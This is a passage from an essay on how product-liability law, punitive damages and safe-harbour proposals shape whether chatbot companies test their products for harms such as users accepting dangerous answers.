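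An internal test can still hurt a company by showing that it knew about a specific, measured defect before it released the product. This evidence matters most for punitive damages, which in California can depend on whether the company consciously disregarded people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), the evidence included crash tests in which the fuel system of Ford's Pinto had failed. Ford had sold the car without making inexpensive changes. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge reduced to $3.5 million. Without those tests, it would have been harder to accuse Ford of knowing about the danger, though easier to accuse it of not testing.

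The conclusion therefore depends on what the company would do with a bad result. If it would fix the problem, the test is good evidence of care, but if it expects the fix to be too expensive or unpopular, it has a legal reason not to test. We would then expect companies to avoid testing for harms whose fixes are expensive or unpopular, whether they blame those harms on the user or the system. OpenAI's first scores for emotional reliance are consistent with this, since the company published the older model's poor result alongside a much better one for its replacement.

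Lawmakers could weaken the incentive with a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. Htin notes that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, has supported safe harbours to encourage audits, and cites a Texas law that protects developers who follow NIST's framework or another recognised one. The Texas law also protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so its protection doesn't extend to an injured user's negligence suit.

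Htin would let developers use compliance with any widely recognised standard as evidence of reasonable care. This could encourage more testing, but it could also reward paperwork, because a company might document every step of a framework without finding out whether people accept its chatbot's wrong answers.

IEC's device standard offers a better model. If a manufacturer follows the whole process, including evaluating the final interface, its device is presumed acceptably safe to use unless objective evidence, such as reports from after the device went on sale, shows otherwise. A chatbot company could get similar protection by measuring how often people accept dangerous answers and acting on the result, and lose it if users kept getting hurt in the same way.
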